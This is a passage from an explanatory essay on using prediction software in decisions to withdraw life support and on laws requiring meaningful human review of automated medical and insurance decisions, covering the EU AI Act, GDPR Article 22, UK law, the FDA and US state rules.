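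Another approach is to study patients whose doctors did not withdraw treatment early. Goetze, Rémi and colleagues (2026), in *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy*, followed 101 German patients who were still in a coma three days after a cardiac arrest and continued treatment for at least four weeks. In the first week, five of 29 patients who went on to do well had lost their pupil and corneal reflexes, a standard sign of a poor prognosis. By the end of the second week, only one of 33 such patients had this sign. No patient with two or more bad signs at that point had a good outcome. Studies in South Korea and Italy, where doctors did not usually withdraw treatment, also found that no patient had a good outcome when two recommended tests both predicted a poor one.

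These results support waiting and combining tests, but finding no errors in a small group is weak evidence that the tests never make them. The pair of tests that identified the most poor outcomes, the reflexes and a recording of brain activity, did not wrongly predict a poor outcome for any of the 20 patients who did well. The true rate of such errors could still be as high as 17%. The pair identified only 10 of the 54 patients who did badly, so most families would get no clear answer from it.

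The difference in timing may partly explain why the American experts were less sure. In the American cohort, the median time from cardiac arrest to withdrawal for a poor neurological prognosis was 76 hours, well before the German tests became most reliable. The German patients whose doctors withdrew treatment early died after a median of 11 days. Their test results were as bad as or worse than those of patients who did poorly with continued care, which Goetze and colleagues take as a sign that the doctors had not given up on patients who could have recovered.

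Developers of prediction models cannot avoid the problem, because they have to assign an outcome to each patient in the training data. *Perils of Label Indeterminacy* (2025) compared models of recovery after cardiac arrest that treated the unknown outcomes in different ways. The models made substantially different predictions for patients whose doctors had withdrawn treatment, and ranked those patients in a different order. Nobody can tell which model is right, because nobody knows what would have happened if treatment had continued. A later paper, *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026), uses experts' estimates of those outcomes. This is better than assuming that all these patients would have died, but the model may also learn the experts' pessimism.

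### What happened when clinicians received a prognosis

In 1995, Connors, Dawson and colleagues reported SUPPORT, the best-known trial of computed prognoses, in *A controlled trial to improve care for seriously ill hospitalized patients*. They first observed 4,301 patients at five American teaching hospitals and found that only 47% of doctors knew when their patients wanted to avoid cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR). According to relatives, half of the conscious patients who died in hospital had moderate to severe pain at least half the time.

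The researchers then tested a remedy with another 4,804 patients. Doctors in the intervention group received daily estimates of the patient's chance of surviving up to six months, and predictions about disability and the results of CPR. A trained nurse talked to patients, families and staff about what the patients wanted. None of the five targeted outcomes improved. Patients in the intervention group spent about as long in intensive care, in a coma or on a ventilator before they died as patients in the control group did, and 40% discussed CPR with their doctor, compared with 37% in the control group.

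*Ineffectiveness of the SUPPORT Intervention* considers 11 possible reasons why better information alone did not change what hospitals did. Among them are that staff too readily ignored the nurses, that the intervention was too polite, and that ordinary care had no serious flaws. The last is hard to believe, given the pain that relatives reported.

Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues (2025) found a similar result in *The Impact of Machine Learning Mortality Risk Prediction on Clinician Prognostic Accuracy*. They asked 51 cancer doctors to estimate how long the patients in three vignettes would live, then showed them a prediction supposedly made by an algorithm. The share of accurate estimates rose by about 21 percentage points from 54.9%, but the doctors recommended palliative care and end-of-life planning about as often as before. The researchers based the algorithm's predictions on the same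 figures they used to judge the doctors' accuracy, so the experiment measured how far doctors would move towards a correct prediction, not whether real software could produce one.

Predictions have had more effect when the software also prompted doctors to act. In a randomised trial with 20,506 cancer patients, *Long-term Effect of Machine Learning–Triggered Behavioral Nudges on Serious Illness Conversations*, doctors received predictions of death and prompts to talk to high-risk patients about their priorities. The share of high-risk encounters with such a conversation rose from 3.4% to 13.5%, and the share of patients who received cancer drugs near the end of life fell from 10.4% to 7.5%. By contrast, an Australian trial that only notified hospital doctors about older patients near the end of life did not reduce admissions to intensive care (*Impact of a prospective feedback loop aimed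 at reducing non-beneficial treatments*).

A prompt can change care without a computed prognosis. Courtright, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Nudging clinicians to promote serious illness communication for critically ill patients*, studied 3,500 intensive care stays by seriously ill patients on ventilators. The record system asked some doctors to write down a prognosis, some to state whether they had offered comfort-focused care and, if not, why, and some to do both. Length of stay, the main outcome, did not change. When doctors were asked only about comfort care, 10.9% of patients went to a hospice, compared with 7.3% under usual care, and doctors ordered comfort care about a day earlier. Mortality did not differ detectably.

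Only these two results out of 22 secondary measures changed, so chance may have played a part. PulmCCM's *Atrium Health and UPenn test pressuring doctors to offer more comfort care* objects that the prompt pressured doctors by making them justify not offering to stop life support for, say, a 50-year-old. The criticism is fair, because doctors who planned to withdraw treatment did not have to explain why they had not waited.

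### Software that predicts the doctors' decision

A system from Amsterdam predicts how doctors would decide whether to withdraw treatment. Thoral, de Metz and colleagues (2026), in *Behaviour artificial intelligence technology to support the decision-making process*, gave 36 intensive care doctors 25 invented cases each and asked them to choose between continuing treatment, continuing for a trial week and withdrawing. The model built from their answers takes a patient's details and displays the percentage of colleagues who would make each choice. In one example, 9% would continue without a time limit.

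The percentage describes doctors' opinions, including their values, and contains no evidence about whether the patient will recover. In the model, raising a patient's age from 40 to 85 pushed the decision towards withdrawal about 1.7 times as strongly as learning that the patient or family would most likely find the expected disability unacceptable. A doctor might defend that weighting because age also affects the chance of recovery, but patients have not agreed to it.

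Thoral and colleagues warn that the system may reinforce majority opinion. They also see a benefit in making the doctors' reasons explicit, which seems right if the team uses the model to examine its own habits. For example, a department that learns how heavily it weighs age can discuss whether age should count that much. But showing the model's percentage at the bedside might just discourage the one doctor who disagrees.

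### How well surrogates know the patient's wishes

Surrogates often misjudge what patients want. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* compares studies in which patients and surrogates separately answered questions about treatment in hypothetical illnesses. Median agreement was 71%, with a range of 33% to 100%. In one study, surrogates who had already discussed the patient's preferences were considerably more accurate.

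*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* describes surrogates as no more reliable than chance. If chance means a coin toss, that does not fit a median of 71%. *Predicting patient reported outcome measures* makes the narrower claim that estranged relatives, friends and court-appointed surrogates often do no better than chance.

People deciding about life support can err by relying on their own values. Psychiatric News' *Personal Values Affect Decisions About Life-Sustaining Care for Older Patients* (2026) reports a study in which nearly 6,000 people read about an unconscious 85-year-old. Those who would want life support for themselves were more likely to recommend it. Respondents were also 18.6 percentage points less likely to recommend it for a patient with dementia, even when the patient's advance directive asked for it. The vignettes left out the patient's chance of survival, so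 some respondents may have assumed that dementia lowered it.

### Patient preference predictors

A patient preference predictor is software that estimates which treatment a patient would choose. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* recounts that Annette Rid and David Wendler formally proposed one in 2014. They wanted to survey many people about their circumstances, values and treatment choices, then use the patterns to predict the wishes of patients who could no longer speak. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* proposes a more individual version, an LLM trained further on the patient's own writings, and argues that even predictions from survey data might be more accurate than those of most relatives.

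Higher accuracy would not necessarily make a predictor safer. Suppose 75 of 100 patients would refuse a ventilator and 25 would want one. A program that always answered "refuse" would be right about 75 patients, more than the typical surrogate, but all 25 who wanted treatment would lose it. Surrogates might be right about 56 of the 75 and 15 of the 25, or 71 in all. They would wrongly continue treatment for 19 people and wrongly stop it for ten. Surrogates would therefore make more mistakes in total, but they would make the irreversible mistake, wrongly stopping treatment, less often.

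There is little evidence on how well the personal versions perform. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*, from June 2026, finds that it is not yet known whether AI predicts patients' wishes better or worse than surrogates do. It also cites a review in which about 30% of patients changed their preferences unpredictably. A model trained on what Hans wrote at 50 could describe him accurately at that age and still be wrong about what he wanted at 62. His wife could make the same mistake, but she might have noticed that his wishes had changed.

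*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* (Marchegiani, 2026) argues that personalized patient preference predictors (P4s) face a dilemma. If a patient's messages contain evidence of what she wanted, her family and doctors can read them, with more context than a generated answer would preserve. If the messages contain no such evidence, the model will produce a plausible answer based on what other people tend to want. When nobody has time to read 20 years of email, software should find and display the relevant messages rather than predict her choice, so that the family can judge whether a remark after a funeral was a considered wish or a passing mood.

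The objection from authenticity would apply even to an accurate predictor. Suppose most people of a woman's age, religion and education refuse feeding tubes, and the software correctly predicts from this that she would too. She might have refused for her own reasons, or after a struggle that the statistics do not capture. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides substituted judgment into a factual question, what the patient would have chosen, and a moral claim that others should act on the answer. A predictor can address only the factual question. People could partly meet the objection by choosing in advance whether doctors may consult a predictor about them, because its use would then reflect their own wishes.

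Relatives could also benefit. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* emphasises how stressful it is to make a life-or-death prediction about someone you love from limited information. A model's prediction might relieve a daughter who fears she is imposing her own wishes, but it might burden her further if it contradicts what she believes her father wanted. If an LLM writes its answer in her father's style, she may find the answer very hard to doubt, which is a reason to avoid that format.

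### Whether to reserve the decision

Irreversibility is a good reason to reserve a decision for a person only if that person can prevent some mistakes. There is some evidence that people can prevent mistaken withdrawals, mainly by waiting. *Factors influencing withdrawal of life-sustaining treatments* describes patients who survived and recovered well after doctors delayed withdrawal to arrange organ donation. A doctor can also repeat a test once sedatives have worn off, or ask whether the family has understood the prognosis.

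The argument from responsibility applies too. If Hans's wife asks a year later why treatment stopped, his doctor should be able to explain what the tests found, what remained uncertain and how her account of his wishes affected the decision.

The first argument against reserving the decision for humans is that it depends heavily on who is involved. One of Elmer's experts gave a lower chance of recovery than the typical colleague in nine of 12 cases, and another gave a higher one in 20 of 26. In a hospital, whether Hans lives might depend on who is on duty. His surrogate would also have a 29% chance of misjudging his wishes, so it is hard to claim that human decisions reliably give patients what they want.

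This is a strong argument for improving the prognosis and the evidence of the patient's wishes, but a weaker one for letting software decide. In many other tasks, a hospital could test whether software alone makes fewer mistakes than people. Here it can't detect the worst mistakes, because patients who might have recovered die after treatment is withdrawn. Consistency can't replace that test, because a model that learned from premature withdrawals would consistently repeat them. Even a perfect prognosis wouldn't establish whether Hans would have wanted the life it predicted.

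### Three roles for software

A hospital could give software no role in these decisions. Misleading scores would then not influence doctors, and families would know that nobody had reduced the patient to a score. But doctors' own prognoses would still vary and could still be self-fulfilling. Excluding software makes most sense when the only available model was trained on data from patients whose treatment doctors had withdrawn, and its developers cannot say how they handled those patients' outcomes.

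Software could also provide evidence for the discussion. A doctor might tell Hans's family that the team expects a very small chance of recovery and that a model estimates 4%. She should also tell them what the model counts as recovery and how many similar patients were treated long enough to show whether they would recover. In the protocol for a trial of fever treatment after cardiac arrest (*Fever management with or without a temperature control device*), an outside physician assesses the prognosis no earlier than 72 hours after the patient enters the trial and makes no recommendation about withdrawal. Software could follow the same rule. Doctors and relatives might still defer to the number, as clinicians did in the experiments with wrong advice, and treat 4% as zero.

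The remaining role for software is to prompt doctors to reconsider before they withdraw treatment, whereas Courtright's prompt was to consider comfort care. Suppose doctors plan to withdraw treatment from 100 patients because of a poor prognosis, and eight would recover if treatment continued. The software flags 25 patients, including five of the eight, and the doctors wait a week and repeat the tests on those 25. Five people gain a chance to live, while the other 20 spend another week on life support without benefit.

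That week can harm the patient, as the pain that relatives reported in SUPPORT shows. If Hans had told his wife that he would never want to be kept alive by machines, whatever the odds, the prompt should not delay the withdrawal, because a better prognosis would not change his wishes. For other patients, an extra week is usually a smaller harm than a death from mistaken withdrawal, so this role is the best use of imperfect software.

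The prompt could still cause omission errors, as a low triage ranking can by reassuring a nurse. The 75 patients whom the software did not flag include three who could recover, so doctors should complete the recommended waiting period and tests for every patient before looking at the software's result.

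## What the law requires of the human decision-maker

A hospital can choose when its doctors see a computed prognosis, but the law sets minimum requirements for how people use such software. Some rules require only that a person be able to understand and override the software. Others require a person to make the decision, or to review it if the patient asks.

The difference matters when a doctor approves everything the software recommends. Suppose it makes recommendations about 1,000 people in a month. The doctor spends about four seconds on each, a little over an hour in all, and changes none of them, though she has the power to refuse. Whether anybody has broken the law depends on which rule applies, and sometimes on whether she was approving care or denying it.

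### Being able to understand and override the software

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets detailed requirements for systems it classes as high-risk. The amended text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires developers to supply these systems in a form that lets the people overseeing them understand their limits, interpret and override their output, and stop the system. Developers must also enable those people to "remain aware" of automation bias, which the article mentions by name.

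These are duties to make oversight possible. A developer could arguably meet them with a clear manual, a warning about automation bias and a working override button, even if nobody presses the button. But the article also requires that people be able to oversee the system "effectively", which allows a stricter reading. If tests showed that trained users almost never caught the system's errors, a regulator could argue that the design had failed this requirement.

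*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) argues that the law wrongly places the duty on the developer, since automation bias depends partly on the work setting, which the hospital controls. The paper also questions whether lawmakers should have required only awareness of the bias instead of regulating the risk itself. The experiments support this doubt, since training did not stop the physicians in Qazi's first trial from accepting planted errors.

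Article 26 requires the hospital itself to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A hospital that gave a doctor 1,000 files and an hour to approve them would struggle to show that it had supported her, but the Act does not specify how long a check should take. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, the Act requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anybody acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border control. It has no such rule for diagnoses or decisions about benefits.

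### Which systems the AI Act covers, and when

The Act lists public benefits and emergency triage among its high-risk uses. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight*, the benefits category covers systems that public authorities use to judge who is eligible for essential help, including health care, and to grant, reduce or reclaim it. Diagnostic software usually counts as high-risk because it is a medical device that needs an outside assessment.

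A system can be high-risk even if a person makes the final decision. The European Commission's *Essential Services* gives the example of software that recommends to a case handler whether someone should receive unemployment benefit. Software that ranks older people for scarce home-care hours is also high-risk, as is a chatbot that answers a case handler's legal questions about a particular claim.

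Some of the Commission's exemptions depend on a human check. Software that summarises medical reports for a benefits decision can avoid high-risk status because the case handler must review the relevant information in the reports before deciding. That check is hard to rely on. If the handler reads only the summary, the reason for the exemption disappears, but the system remains largely unregulated.

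The Commission also excludes software for managing health-insurance claims from the insurance category, which covers risk assessment and pricing. A private European insurer could therefore automate refusals much as Cigna did without coming under that category. Software that only follows rules written by people may fall outside the Act entirely, because the Act's definition of AI excludes it. Some of the most harmful benefits systems were of this kind.

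None of the Act's high-risk requirements apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which came into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them:

| System | High-risk requirements apply from |
|---|---|
| Listed uses, including public benefits and emergency triage | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, including medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Older systems already in use | Only after a significant change in design |
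| Older systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

A private hospital that buys diagnostic software in early 2028 could therefore use it for years without Article 14 applying, as long as the developer doesn't significantly change the design. The Commission may also limit particular requirements where medical-device law already gives equivalent protection.

The same regulation softened a duty that already applied to organisations that use AI. They previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, but now they have to take measures to support that understanding, which is easier to satisfy with a short course.

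### The American test of independent review

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, but a 2016 law exempts some software that advises health professionals. To qualify, the software must let professionals independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they are not meant to "rely primarily" on those recommendations. Software that analyses medical images cannot qualify, even if it meets this condition.

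The FDA's January 2026 guidance kept this test but loosened another part of the agency's policy. The 2022 guidance expected exempt software to offer the professional more than one option. The FDA no longer intends to enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. It still expects developers to explain the software's inputs, its method and the evidence behind it. The agency has also treated urgent decisions as poorly suited to the exemption, because doctors in an emergency do not have time to review the recommendation.

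Like Article 14, this is a test of the product. The test is whether a doctor could check the recommendation, and the FDA does not supervise whether she did. A fluent explanation might even help a product pass while making its errors more persuasive. The LLM's explanations made its errors more persuasive to members of the public who judged photographs of moles.

### A person must make the decision

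European data-protection law comes closer to regulating what the doctor does. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) read this in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the person never invokes it.

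The prohibition has three exceptions. An organisation may automate a decision if it needs to do so for a contract with the person, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Decisions based on health data also require safeguards and either explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

The case began when a lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA told her the score but refused to say how it had weighted the information behind it, and argued that the lender had made the decision. The Court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. Otherwise, SCHUFA could avoid the rules by calling its score preparation, and the woman would have to seek an explanation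 from the lender, which had never seen the calculation.

The CJEU based its judgment on the German court's finding that a low score led to a refusal in almost all cases (Verfassungsblog, 2023). It did not examine what loan officers were thinking. A claimant relying on this reasoning would therefore need evidence of how often the lender follows the score, which is easier to obtain than evidence of an employee's state of mind.

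It is less clear how far this applies to medicine. An outside company that sells risk scores to hospitals resembles SCHUFA, especially if hospitals almost always follow the scores. When a hospital runs the software itself, it is more natural to ask whether the hospital's own decision was solely automated. A high rate of agreement with the software is ambiguous evidence, because a careful doctor will rarely disagree with software that is rarely wrong. It would be odd to treat her as uninvolved in the decision because the software is accurate.

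Article 22 addresses both ways oversight can fail. A doctor who approves a result without looking at the data does not meet the European guidance that Holm and colleagues quote, and neither does an official who has no authority to overrule the result. A legislature can still authorise the official's system if it provides safeguards.

These rules may change. The Council of the EU announced on 21 October that member states had agreed a position on simplifying data-protection law (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* describes the negotiations that follow. The original proposal would have weakened Article 22, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*, but an early compromise text left that change out. The existing article applies until the EU adopts an amendment.

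### Meaningful involvement in the United Kingdom

The UK inherited Article 22 but has replaced it with provisions in the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, under which a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The new provisions took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions (Erskine-Fox, *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*).

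The new wording makes it harder to pass off a signature as human involvement, but the consequences of failing the test are often milder. The UK now generally allows automated decisions with safeguards, whereas the old law prohibited them with exceptions. The regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), describes the result as "a right of challenge with safeguards", according to the legal blog Inside Privacy.

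British hospitals have less freedom than British lenders to automate decisions. The law firm Wiggin notes that strict limits remain for sensitive data, including health data. An automated decision that uses such data generally needs explicit consent, or a substantial public interest combined with a contract or legal authority.

The Act does not define "meaningful". On 31 March 2026, the ICO opened a consultation on draft guidance, and the law firm Edwin Coe expected a final version later in the year, with a statutory code to follow. Chambers, a legal publisher, says that in recruitment the involvement must be active and genuine, and the person must be able to change the outcome before it takes effect, so an appeal afterwards would not be enough. A draft impact assessment by the ICO (2026) found evidence that organisations apply the idea inconsistently.

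### Refusals of medical cover in the United States

American law has no general equivalent of Article 22, but it protects some patients whose insurers refuse to pay. Federal rules require Medicare Advantage plans, the private plans that cover many older Americans, to consider the patient's medical history, doctors' recommendations and clinical notes when judging medical need. A physician or other professional with suitable expertise must review the case before a plan refuses care as unnecessary.

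Medicare's administrators said in February 2024 that a health plan may use an algorithm to predict how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital, but may not end the care based on that prediction alone. The plan must establish that the individual patient no longer meets the coverage criteria. The patients suing UnitedHealth allege roughly this kind of failure.

California's SB 1120, in effect since January 2025, is more explicit about what the reviewer must do. Software may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical need. Only a licensed physician or another competent licensed professional may decide medical need, and they must first consider the treating provider's recommendation, the patient's history and the individual circumstances.

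Other states have followed with different wording:

- Texas, from September 2025, barred insurers' reviewers from using an automated system to make an adverse determination "wholly or partly". Read literally, this restricts software that only contributes to a refusal.
- Arizona, from July 2026, required an insurer's medical director to review each medical-necessity denial individually and exercise independent judgment, without relying solely on a recommendation from any other source.

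Arizona's requirement of independent judgment comes closest to addressing automation bias, because a director could read the whole file and still fail to exercise such judgment. It would also be the hardest to enforce for the same reason. State insurance laws also leave large gaps, since they generally do not cover Medicare Advantage plans or employers that pay their workers' medical claims themselves.

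All these coverage rules apply only to refusals, so an insurer may let software approve a claim without human review. The rules resemble the arrangement suggested for hardship assessment, in which software may grant relief but only a person may refuse it.

### A person must review the decision on request

Where the GDPR allows an automated decision because of a contract or consent, the person affected can still give their view, contest the result and ask for a human to intervene. The UK has similar safeguards and also requires the organisation to tell people about the decision. In Medicare Advantage, a patient can appeal a refusal. If the refusal was based on medical need, a physician who took no part in the original decision must reconsider it.

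Review on request takes much less staff time than reviewing every case, but it does little for people who cannot wait or do not know that anything went wrong. When someone does ask, the reviewer needs the authority to change the decision, because the person's right under the GDPR to express a point of view would mean little if nobody could act on it. The reviewer also needs to do more than rerun the same software on the same data, which will usually give the same answer.

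### Permission to act without a clinician

Some authorities have allowed software to do a clinical task by itself. In 2018, the FDA authorised IDx-DR, a system that examines photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease and reports a result without a clinician interpreting the image. A patient with a positive result goes to an eye specialist. The task is narrow, and the FDA based its decision on a clinical trial of the system.

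Utah allowed software to make a prescribing decision through a programme that relaxes some rules for companies testing AI. In January 2026, the state announced a pilot in which an AI system from Doctronic renews prescriptions for people with chronic conditions. The pilot covers about 190 common drugs and excludes controlled substances. Physicians were to review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, after which the system could renew prescriptions without a physician approving each one.

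This arrangement concentrates human effort on the first 250 renewals, which can reveal a common fault but are too few to rule out a rare one. If a dangerous error occurs once in 1,000 renewals, the chance of seeing none in the first 250 is 0.999^250, or about 78%. A class of drug could therefore pass its initial review despite such an error, so the state would need to keep checking a sample.

These permissions are exceptions. A bill introduced in Congress in January 2025 would let AI qualify as a prescriber if the state authorised it and the FDA had cleared the software. Without such a rule, prescribing usually remains the job of a licensed professional, who is answerable for it even if software handles most of the process.

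### The doctor who approves in seconds

The table applies each rule to the doctor with 1,000 recommendations. It assumes that she changed nothing and that the decisions had serious effects.

| Rule | Do her approvals break it? | Evidence that would decide the matter |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | Not by themselves, and the article does not apply yet | Design documents and user tests showing that people could not check or override the system |
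| AI Act, Article 26 | Possibly, once it applies, if the hospital gave her too little time, training or authority | Staffing plans, quotas and training records |
| FDA's independent-review test | No, because it concerns the software | Signs that the developer meant doctors to rely primarily on the software |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Probably, unless an exception applies | Time on each case, which records she opened, and her power to refuse |
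| UK data-protection law | Probably, if the decisions used health data without a permitted basis; otherwise only if safeguards are missing | The same records, with the notices and consent forms that patients received |
| Medicare Advantage rules | Yes, if she was refusing care as unnecessary | Proof that nobody reviewed the patient's own records before the refusal |
| California's SB 1120 | Yes, if she was denying, delaying or modifying care on medical grounds | The same proof |
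| Right to review on request | Only if she was the reviewer | The patient's submission and signs that nobody read it |

Computer logs would provide the best evidence. At 250 words a minute, a person reads about 17 words in four seconds, too few to cover a clinical note. The hospital might reply that she had read the files earlier, so an investigator should compare the approval times with the log of who opened each record. If every recommendation was correct, that would matter for damages, but it would not show that she had considered each patient's history, which California's law requires even when the refusal is right.

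A patient who suspects that nobody read the file cannot see these logs. The GDPR helps by requiring organisations to be able to demonstrate that they comply with its basic principles, including lawfulness. The AI Act will generally require hospitals to keep a high-risk system's automatic logs for at least six months. In an American lawsuit, the patient may need a court order to obtain such records, as the plaintiffs in the UnitedHealth case did.

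The law is much harder to apply to a doctor who spends five minutes on each file and still accepts whatever the software recommends. Her logs look excellent, she has opened the right records, and she has the authority to refuse. If her deference comes from automation bias, she may believe that she reached each conclusion herself. Planted errors could reveal the problem, but none of these rules expressly requires a hospital or insurer to test its reviewers that way.
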